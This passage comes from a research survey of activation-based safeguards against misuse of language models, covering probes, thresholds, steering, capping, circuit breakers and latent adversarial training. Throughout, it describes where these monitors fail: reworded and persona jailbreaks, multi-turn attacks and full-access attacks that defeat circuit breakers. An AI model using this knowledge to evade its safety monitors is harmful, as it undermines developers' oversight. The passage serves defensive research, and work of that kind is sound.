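The linear probes in the table could probably have performed better, because Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training methods for larger probes. On a dozen public datasets, their linear probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for a standard linear method from earlier research. Better training would not stop long prompts from diluting an average, but it might reduce the running average's false alarms.

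They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at designs that use maximum scores, and the final one performed about as well as the rolling probe. However, the search used some long prompts to rank the designs, an advantage the rolling probe lacked.

### Comparing probes with Gemini itself

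Kramár and colleagues also asked language models whether the prompts were harmful. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations the probes read, so the comparison comes close to testing whether reading a model's internals works better than asking the model. The table includes a second version of the rolling probe, which, when in use, takes the highest token score instead of the highest window average.

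| | Selected probe | Same design with a maximum | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 12.75% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.12% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.25% | 22.01% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Public jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 3.58% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
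| Reworded attacks missed | 42.46% | 22.97% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| Weighted error over all nine sets | 2.64% | 2.50% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

In the paper's results, Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than the rolling probe with a maximum, although the latest version still states in one place that this probe outperforms all the language models. The introduction accurately describes the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro and better than the smaller Flash-Lite, which had an error of 3.71%.

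The reported totals also fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the paper's stated 5. With a weight of 5, the same error rates give totals of about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the probe with a maximum and 4.1% for Pro. The probe would then beat Pro, but still not Flash.

The selected probe missed far fewer public jailbreaks than Flash did, but about twice as many reworded attacks. It also did badly on attacks that develop over several messages, though its training data included only 41 of these. Flash had fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, so part of the probe's advantage on public jailbreaks may come from a more sensitive threshold, but that cannot explain why the probe missed more of the reworded attacks.

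Neither method is accurate enough to refuse requests by itself. A false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts is 14 times the share of all traffic that Anthropic's system would have refused. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies only the prompts in between, which can be fewer than 10% of all prompts.

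This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is much more certain than the reduction in error, because the confidence intervals are wide and most of them overlap. The researchers also compared possible thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best one look slightly better than it is.

DeepMind has since added probes that detect cyber misuse to the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings directly informed this deployment, but they do not report how often the probes flag real traffic.

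### A probe that generalised well

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had more encouraging results with a different target in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes were meant to detect conversations in which an AI model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or financial decisions. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using only synthetic conversations generated by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and requests to use software tools.

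Probes for detecting high-stakes conversations reached an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the compute. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model detected 55%. Training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it noticeably. With more examples, probes outperformed the best language model prompted to do the same task.

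Averaging over all tokens worked nearly as well as attention in these tests. This fits the Gemini results, because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a harmful request may be one line in a large body of code. The best way to combine tokens therefore depends on whether the evidence is likely to be spread through the input or concentrated in a small part of it.

The tests were easier than live monitoring in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, though people who checked samples mostly agreed with the labels. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous conversations. Even so, a single word could cause the probe to misclassify an input. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so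 when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

High stakes are also easier to recognise from the subject of a request than harmful intent is. A question about a drug overdose is high-stakes whether it comes from a nurse or a poisoner, but a safeguard against misuse has to treat the two cases differently. A probe that mainly recognises dangerous subjects could therefore do well in these tests but detect jailbreaks poorly.

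### Do probes recognise harm or wording?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained classifiers on the last layer's activations for the last token, in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but ranged from close to zero to about 43% on harmful prompts from other datasets. One classifier for Llama-3.1-70B treated nearly all unfamiliar prompts as harmless. It judged 95% of the harmless ones correctly but recognised only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test collection.

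To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labeled most of the new prompts as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts to no longer resemble the originals, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

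Wang and colleagues also found that just counting words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar datasets, usually above 95%. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with altered prompts, because it shows that those datasets are easy to separate by wording, not that the probes used only wording. Still, the harmless training prompts were general instructions and questions, so the phrasing of a request was a reliable clue to harm during training. A developer could remove that clue by adding harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones.

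### Risky topics and harmful intent

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested more directly whether probes can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. For example, the legitimate request might be to analyse malware during an authorised investigation, and the harmful one to deploy it. Schwarz used language models to write such pairs, reviewed them by hand and kept 450, of which the main test used 70.

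Schwarz built probes for five open models using the usual method, subtracting the average activations of 100 everyday instructions from those of 100 standard harmful requests. Schwarz then set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests from the same source. AUROC was at least 0.996 on a broad test but only 0.70 to 0.86 on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

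The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a monitor has to use one threshold for all requests. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner 7, while the two requests in a pair about fraud score 5 and 3. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless malware request. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate on the remaining pairs was still 23% to 33%.

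More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite mistake, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests while blocking at most 21% of the harmless ones. Classifiers trained on matched pairs separated new pairs well, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for the three models tested. The activations therefore contain the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes trained on the broad data did not learn to use it.

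Reading activations may not have been necessary to get this information. Classifiers that only counted words or groups of letters had an AUROC of about 0.55 after broad training, much worse than the probes, but reached 0.95 once Schwarz also trained them on matched pairs. The pairs were synthetic, and no second person checked the labels. An AI judge agreed with 94% of the labels but found that only 72% of the pairs had matching framing, so some pairs were probably easier to tell apart by their wording than Schwarz intended.

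Schwarz's original probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless but tricky prompts in XSTest, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged at least 40%. The probes differed in layer, training data and how they combined tokens, so both results could be right. Schwarz's probes still blocked most legitimate requests on sensitive topics, so a low false positive rate on one collection of tricky prompts does not guarantee a low rate on other harmless requests.

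This problem appears smaller for probes with better training data. Anthropic trained its classifiers on both permitted and forbidden requests about the same sciences, and DeepMind included harmless security questions in training. DeepMind's selected probe flagged 6.71% of new security questions, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Pro. That rate is still high for security professionals, but it is far below the 69% or more in Schwarz's tests.

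### Applying a rule to a case

Some judgements require comparing two pieces of information. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested probes and text filters that are supposed to check whether a case violates a written rule, such as a data protection law. The tests covered 20 areas of regulation. Their own probe, which read a small Llama model, separated violations from acceptable cases with an AUROC of 0.952 with the rule present and 0.955 after they deleted it. The probe was recognising cases that sounded like violations, without using the rule.

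The researchers then built a test in which neither the rule nor the case alone determines the answer. For instance, keeping data for 400 days violates a rule to delete it within 90 days but complies with a rule to keep it for at least 90 days. Deleting the data after 30 days complies with the first rule and violates the second. They wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases, which gave 800 pairings of a rule with a case, each with a definite answer.

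Existing probes and text filters had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing. Retraining a probe on these examples raised the best AUROC to only 0.67. A language model also did no better than chance when it had to answer in a single token, but it reached 0.849 when it could reason step by step. Sadhu and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on only 40 of the 200 sets, and it used more compute, so the result shows that the task is solvable but doesn't establish that it requires reasoning.

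A jailbreak probe isn't usually given a rule to apply when it runs, because its training labels already reflect the developer's rules, so the finding doesn't mean it will fail at its ordinary task. But a developer who changes the rules has to retrain the probe, and requests whose harmfulness depends on a combination of facts may need a second-stage monitor that can reason. Reading text instead of activations would not solve the problem, because text filters that classify in one step also failed.

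### Thresholds that fail on real traffic

Even a probe that ranks prompts well needs a suitable threshold, and the data used to set it can matter as much as the detector. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read internal signals on four open models and twelve kinds of jailbreak. The detectors included a simple linear probe and the one from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues that follows a prompt's path through the layers. Its designers had reported that it caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B with a false positive rate of 5%.

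The researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of tidy, human-written instructions. On real conversations from ToxicChat, the path-following detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model, and the linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. Real users write in more varied ways than the people who compile datasets, so a detector scores their prompts as more unusual.

Setting the thresholds on real conversations brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, the path-following detector's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Its designers had also used ToxicChat, but Tehabsim and colleagues could not reconstruct the designers' exact procedure for choosing a threshold, so it is unclear why the results differ. At a false positive rate of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although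 some had an AUROC above 0.95.

AUROC can hide this problem because it includes performance at false positive rates too high for any service to accept. Suppose 8% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack, and the rest score lower than every attack. A random attack then scores higher than a random harmless prompt 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. Yet a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. The path-following detector had a similar result on Llama-3, where its AUROC for one kind of jailbreak was 0.918 but it caught only 0.2% of those attacks.

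The detector compares each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers also changed. On Llama-3, replacing a quarter of the harmful examples with prompts similar to that jailbreak raised detection of that jailbreak from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven kinds from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other kinds from 47% to under 10%. A developer who repairs a detector after a new attack therefore has to check whether it still catches the old ones.

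A company with a live service can use its own traffic to set thresholds, as Anthropic was able to do with its month-long trial. This removes much of the false-alarm problem, provided the company resets the thresholds as its users change. It cannot do the same for attacks nobody has tried yet, because it has no examples of them.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that were fixed in advance. Attackers who optimise their prompts against a particular activation monitor can often defeat it. McKenzie and colleagues note that such attacks often require access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack when a company keeps its weights private. They still advise against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions.

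DeepMind is equally cautious about the probes it has deployed. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite researchers who argue that this may be impossible. They found that all their methods, including the language models, were far from robust against jailbreaks. Their probes make monitoring cheaper and help it cope with long prompts, but neither benefit protects against an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it passes.

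This weakens the hope that monitors that read internals are harder to fool than monitors that read text. Anthropic argues that attackers have less control over a model's activations than over its words. Even if that is true, attackers only have to change the activations enough to mislead one small classifier. Schwarz's probes failed on matched pairs even though the activations contained the distinction they needed. A language model that judges the text can draw on a much broader understanding, which may be why Flash caught more of the reworded attacks than the probe on Flash's own activations.

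The results do not refute Anthropic's argument either. DeepMind's probes read one layer and only the prompt, while Anthropic's reads every layer and keeps checking as the model answers, which gives an attacker more to disguise. On public jailbreaks, DeepMind's selected probe also missed fewer attacks than Flash. Like Anthropic's tests, these results suggest that a probe is most useful alongside a text monitor, because the two make different mistakes. An attacker then has to get past both, as long as the probe can't clear a suspicious prompt on its own.

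## Changing activations to stop a harmful answer

A probe only reads a model's activations, so other software has to stop a harmful answer. A developer can instead change the activations so that the model does not produce it. Some methods do this while the model runs, and others train the change into the weights.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) gives the main argument for intervening, which is that the internal representations a model uses to write a harmful answer do not depend on the prompt that triggered it. If so, disrupting those representations would also work against new jailbreaks, and the developer would need examples only of harmful answers, not of every way to ask for them. The argument fails if a model can write the same answer using different representations. The jailbreak that suppressed both signals in the tests by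 Chua and colleagues suggests that this may be possible.

The same argument supports a probe that keeps reading activations while the model writes. But an attacker who fools a probe gets the full answer from an unchanged model, whereas one who faces an intervention also has to keep the model working well enough to write something useful.

### Steering towards refusal

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

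h′ = h + αv,

where h is the list of activations at some layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength. If v is a refusal direction, the model refuses more harmful requests, but it also refuses more harmless ones.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch:

h′ = h + f(s) · αv.

Here s measures how closely the activations line up with a second direction, c, which the researchers estimated from harmful and harmless prompts. Apart from a small adjustment, s is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The function f is 1 if s is on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise, so most harmless prompts pass through unchanged. Once f is 1, the software keeps adding v for the rest of the answer.

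The researchers tested conditional steering on 450 harmful requests and 500 everyday instructions. The table shows refusal rates for three open models with and without it.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, two models with more thorough refusal training, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, refused 76.2% and 88.4% of the harmful requests. Conditional steering brought weakly protected models to about the same refusal rate without retraining them. A developer can also combine several conditions, or reverse one so that, for example, a health assistant refuses everything except questions about health.

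This test measured refusals of harmful requests, not resistance to jailbreaks. The switch is a detector, so it can fail in the same ways as a probe. For example, it might block legitimate requests on sensitive topics, as Schwarz's probes did. A test with everyday instructions would not reveal that. *AlphaSteer* (2025) aims to leave the model's handling of harmless prompts mostly unchanged without a switch, by learning an addition to the activations that should be close to zero for those prompts.

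Steering can also change behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that such side effects persisted under conditional steering. However, its refusal experiments removed refusals instead of adding them, so they are weak evidence about steering as a defence. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared several steering methods with instructions in the prompt. On both models it tested, no steering method was more effective than instructions without causing more side effects. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

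That result may not carry over to jailbreaks, because attackers can often get a model to ignore its instructions. Zou and colleagues instructed a model that accepts images to refuse harmful requests. When the requests were made without an attack, the instruction cut the share that the model answered from 77% to 12%. Under attack, the model answered 96% with the instruction and 91% without it.

### Keeping a projection above a floor

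Activation capping changes a model's activations only when their projection onto a chosen direction is too low, whereas steering moves them by the same amount wherever they start. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed capping in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models play 275 characters, such as a pirate or an oracle, and used the direction that runs from the average activations for role-played answers to the average for normal answers. A low projection on this "Assistant Axis" means that the model has moved away from its usual role, which some jailbreaks try to make it do.

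If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor, capping replaces h with

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0).

Suppose the floor is 2 and the projection v · h is 0.5. The difference is −1.5, which is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −1.5 units of v. This adds 1.5 units and raises the projection to 2. If the projection were 3, the difference would be 1, the minimum of 1 and 0 would be 0, and nothing would change. Steering with a strength of 1.5 would also raise 0.5 to 2, but it would raise 3 to 4.5.

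Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections from 912,000 normal and role-played answers, which was close to the average for normal answers. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The test used 1,100 prompts with jailbreaks that change the model's persona. Without any intervention, the three models gave harmful answers to these prompts between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama and did not lower their scores on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. The reduction is large, but capping is a weak defence by itself, because a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still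 give them more than 30% of the time. The researchers chose the layers and the floor based on results from these same tests, which probably makes the outcome look slightly too good. None of the ability tests directly measures wrongful refusals.

A capped model does not always refuse. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information for traders. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or declined the harmful questions.

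The axis measures how far the model is from its usual role, not how harmful its answer is. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant role, although a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Capping should therefore do little against a jailbreak that leaves the model in its usual role.

In an independent study, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) estimated the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal answers projected below the English floor on average. Enforcing that floor would therefore alter normal answers in all of these languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether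 this would make the answers worse.

The direction transferred across languages better than the floor did. When the researchers steered the model towards the assistant in nine languages, the share of persona-based jailbreaks that got clear harmful help fell from 51% to 23%. At high strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis. These results support Lu and colleagues' finding that the axis affects these jailbreaks, and suggest that a developer would need to set the floor separately for each language.

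### Circuit breakers

Steering and capping change the activations every time the model runs. Zou and colleagues instead trained models so that their activations on harmful content no longer resemble the original model's. They named the method "circuit breakers", after the electrical safety switch.

The training compares two copies of the model, one frozen and one that learns. Let a(x) be the frozen copy's activations for a text x, and a′(x) those of the learning copy. For a harmful text x and a harmless text z, the loss is

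L = c₁ · max(0, cos(a(x), a′(x))) + c₂ · |a(z) − a′(z)|.

The first term is large when the two copies represent harmful text in similar ways. Training pushes a positive cosine down to 0, where the new activations are at right angles to the old ones and the term has no further effect. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text unchanged. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts it until the two terms have equal weight.

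The harmful examples included answers without the requests that would normally come before them. If the requests had been present, a model such as Llama 3 would have started to refuse, and the training would have damaged its refusals. Omitting the requests taught the model what to do once refusal had failed. Under attack, it often begins a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. Training took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

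Zou and colleagues tested two models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack they had not used in training. The average share of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B. Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%.

They also trained probes on the same data, which allows a rare direct comparison between intervening and detecting. The probes read the activations for every token of the answer, and a refusal replaced the answer if they flagged even one token. The researchers set the thresholds so that the probes caused about as many wrongful refusals as the circuit breakers did. The table's figures for harmful answers are averages over plain requests and four kinds of attack, and its figures for wrongful refusals come from 500 harmless requests by real users.

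| Defence | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: wrongful refusals | Llama 3: harmful answers | Llama 3: wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| With a small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

The circuit breakers did best, but the linear probe achieved 80% to 90% of the same reduction. The comparison probably makes the probes look better than they are, because none of the attackers knew about them or tried to evade them. Every defence nearly tripled wrongful refusals in Llama 3, and a rate of 6.2% would be far too high for a large service.

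The protection also depended on which harms the training covered. Models trained on one category of harm resisted attacks in that category well but attacks in other categories less well. Training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, generalised worse than training on a broad one. A developer who uses circuit breakers therefore still has to foresee the kinds of harm, though not each jailbreak.

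### How circuit breakers fared later

Independent tests were less favourable. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that an attacker with full access to the model could defeat the defence every time. Schwinn notes that the result may not apply to attackers who can only send text, as in a commercial service. Still, the strong reading of Amodei's promise does not hold for this method when attackers have the weights. The attack's success also means the dangerous knowledge was still in the model.

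*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested circuit breakers with 100 jailbreak prompts. The share of safe responses rose from 44% to 74% in Mistral but fell from 84% to 65% in Llama 3. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it contradicts the original paper, where circuit breakers helped Llama 3 against every attack. The two studies used different prompts and judged the answers differently, so it is unclear which result is more typical. The later paper also proposes a competing defence, which did better on both models.

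Damage to harmless answers may be the more serious problem. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained models with circuit breakers and counted how often they answered with gibberish when given harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3 did so 77% of the time and Mistral 22%. A test that counts only refusals would have missed these failures. The original paper did count garbled answers as refusals, but it used ordinary conversations. The new training may also have differed from the original. Either way, circuit breakers seem to have disrupted answers to requests that only looked harmful, which is the same error Schwarz found in probes.

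Wertheizer and colleagues propose a defence that trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts differ from another model's. It is meant to stop jailbreaks that attackers develop on one model and then use on another. Such jailbreaks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time against the five models the researchers protected, and none of the harmless answers turned into gibberish. They acknowledge that attackers with full access can get around every defence of this type, including theirs.

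### Training against worst-case activations

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for activations that an unknown jailbreak might cause. Ordinary adversarial training requires prompts that make the model fail, and a developer may not find them all. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, search for harmful changes to the activations instead. If f is the part of the model before a chosen layer and g is the part after it, training looks for weights θ that achieve

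min over θ of Σ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the desired output, ℓ measures the error and δᵢ is a change to the activations no larger than ε. For each example, the software first finds the change that makes the output worst. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output despite the change, and repeats both steps many times.

Many different prompts can lead to similar activations, so one change to the activations in the middle of the model may represent many jailbreaks. But some changes don't correspond to any real prompt, so the model learns to resist attacks that cannot happen.

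Casper and colleagues tested whether the method could remove hidden triggers from models and protect the models against unfamiliar attacks, in one image task and two text tasks. They did not test jailbreaks. The method usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, but the results depended heavily on the choice of layer. In some language experiments, the training made the hidden triggers harder to remove.

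Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the idea to jailbreaks. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would lead it to give a particular harmful answer, then trained it to refuse anyway. In Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak fell from 21.8% to 7.2% with further refusal training alone, and to 2.2% when the researchers added latent adversarial training. They added a simpler form of adversarial training at the same time, so the second drop is not due to latent adversarial training alone.

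After the training, the Llama 3 model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. It still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, down from 100%. For Llama 2 7B, that share fell from 97.6% to 96.2%. These losses are much smaller than those Wertheizer and colleagues found with circuit breakers, where models answered harmless requests with gibberish, though the two studies used different requests. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke the Llama 3 model by hand, with some difficulty.

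Newer evidence suggests that training on activations has an advantage over training on outputs. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training that makes a model's activations for a disguised harmful request match those for the plain version. On most of the five reasoning models in the study, this stopped nearly all attacks, including ones that adapted to the defence. Training the models' outputs on the same pairs of requests became much less effective when attackers adapted. The activation method roughly preserved the models' usefulness. But the study used only 200 harmful requests, half of them for training. The researchers were also testing their own defence, and circuit breakers had looked very strong too until other people tested them.

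### Blocking compared with intervening

When a filter or probe blocks an answer, users can see the block and rephrase the request or complain, and the developer can count the blocks and look for mistakes. An intervention may leave no visible sign. A capped model can redirect the conversation without mentioning it, and a steered model may give a poorer answer. For a student with a legitimate chemistry question, a subtly wrong answer is worse than a refusal. However, a hidden intervention also gives attackers less information about what triggered the defence.

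A developer could restore some of this visibility. Zou and colleagues found that the size and direction of the activations change sharply when a circuit breaker takes effect. They suggest detecting this change with a probe and replacing the garbled text with a message that the request appears harmful.

Interventions can also vary in strength. With a floor of 2, capping barely changes a projection of 1.9 but makes a large correction to one of −5, whereas a blocking system stops both answers completely if both are past its threshold. Small mistakes therefore do less damage with capping, which is useful when harmful and harmless requests overlap. But a partial correction may leave a harmful answer partly useful. If a request seeks help with a biological weapon, a developer would probably prefer to stop the answer altogether.

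Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training are built into the model's weights, so they need no monitor while the model runs, add no delay and cannot be switched off by accident, as Anthropic's biological weapons filters once were. They also remain in place if the developer publishes the model, at least until somebody retrains it. Steering and capping lack these advantages because the software has to apply them at every token. But a defence in the weights is harder to correct than a probe, which a developer can retrain or give a new threshold without touching the model. Each change to the weights could affect any of the model's abilities and requires new tests.

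These are reasons to use trained interventions alongside a monitor. The training could lead the model to begin fewer harmful answers, and the monitor could stop some of the rest and keep a record. Zou and colleagues also suggest combining circuit breakers with probes, though they did not test the combination.

The company Gray Swan, where several of the circuit breaker researchers worked, combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations in Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B. In the original paper, Cygnet gave harmful answers 0.8% of the time on average and scored higher than Llama 3 on tests of ability. Gray Swan (2024) opened it to everyone that July, free on its website and for a fee through its API.

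The largest developers have disclosed less. Anthropic describes capping as research on open-weight models, and Lu and colleagues call its use in commercial products an open challenge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have announced activation-based safeguards for their public models, but these are classifiers and probes, which detect misuse without changing the activations. All three companies publish few details of how they train their models, so any of them could be using a method like latent adversarial training without saying so.

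## Detecting with named features and tracing how a jailbreak works

A probe gives a score without a reason. If it rates a chemistry exchange as 95% likely to be harmful, the developer can't tell whether it responded to a request for a nerve agent, to the word "toxin" or to the phrasing of the question. A developer can build a probe from labelled examples without knowing how the model works. A critic could fairly say that a probe is a classifier that takes little compute and uses activations as its input, and that its success is weak evidence that we understand models.

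This objection matters little for the weak reading of Amodei's promise, because a detector that stops attacks is useful even if nobody can explain it. But an explanation would help where probes have done badly, as when the word "emergency" caused errors in McKenzie and colleagues' probe. A developer who could see which concepts a detector responds to might find such mistakes before users do. Understanding matters even more for the strong reading, because labelled examples cover only the attacks somebody has collected. A guarantee would have to come from knowing how the model produces harmful answers.

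### Sparse autoencoders

Many concepts share the same numbers in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them into features. It rewrites the activations a as a sum of many possible directions, most of which it leaves out for any given token:

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m, with fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and c, wᵢ and bᵢ are further numbers that the autoencoder learns. The number of features, m, is usually much larger than the length of a. Training minimises

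|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

so the sum has to stay close to the original activations while using as little feature activity as possible. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0) for chemistry, (0.6, 0.8) for threats and (0, 1) for France. It can reproduce the activations (2.2, 1.6) exactly as 1 unit of chemistry plus 2 units of threats. It could also use 2.2 units of chemistry and 1.6 of France, but that adds up to 3.8 units instead of 3, so the penalty favours the first version. Researchers or another AI model name the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

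A developer could use a feature as a detector by flagging any exchange in which, say, a "nerve agents" feature passes a threshold. The formula for fᵢ is the same as a linear probe's, except that it replaces negative values with zero. But a probe learns weights that separate harmful examples from harmless ones, whereas an autoencoder learns weights that help reconstruct the activations for all kinds of text. The feature is therefore at a disadvantage on any task with good labelled examples. To be worth using there, it would have to generalise better or be easier to understand.

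In 2025, two groups tested whether it does. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, including conditions in which features might be expected to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels and distribution shift. The feature-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. Simple methods without an autoencoder could also do about as well as the features at discovering misleading patterns in the training data.

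Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Plain probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar datasets. Classifiers restricted to a small number of autoencoder features could match them on familiar data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Other researchers have found plain probes much less reliable outside their training data, so the near-perfect scores are probably due in part to the choice of datasets. The comparison is still informative because the team tested both methods on the same data. Plain probes probably did better partly because an autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, and a plain probe can use the information the autoencoder loses.

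### Combining small elements into rules

A developer can also name the parts of a detector before building it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines 23 "cognitive elements", which are things a model may be doing or discussing at a particular token, such as making a threat, building trust, telling the user to click on something, or discussing taxation. The system detects each element separately and combines the results with logical rules, much as security software uses shared rules to recognise computer viruses.

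To train the detector, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write short texts for each element, such as threatening sentences. They then asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This gave a clearer signal than having the model read the texts. Activations from the attention part of the layers worked best, with an average detection rate of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for the part that processes each token separately. A small network takes the activations in groups of five tokens and gives a probability for every element. It learned from examples of one element at a time but can recognise several at once.

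The system keeps a record of which elements have appeared, usually since the start of the conversation, and checks the rules against it. Four of the nine rules in the paper are:

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threatening AND taxation |
| Phishing | Creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information) |
| Racist content | Creating content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threatening OR hate speech) |
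| Election propaganda | Creating content AND electoral politics |

If the model discusses taxes early in a conversation and threatens someone later, the first rule is triggered. Discussing taxes without a threat breaks no rule. The developer can see which elements triggered a rule and on which tokens, and can make the rule stricter or looser without retraining anything, as long as the necessary elements exist. Adding a new element requires new examples and a retrained detector.

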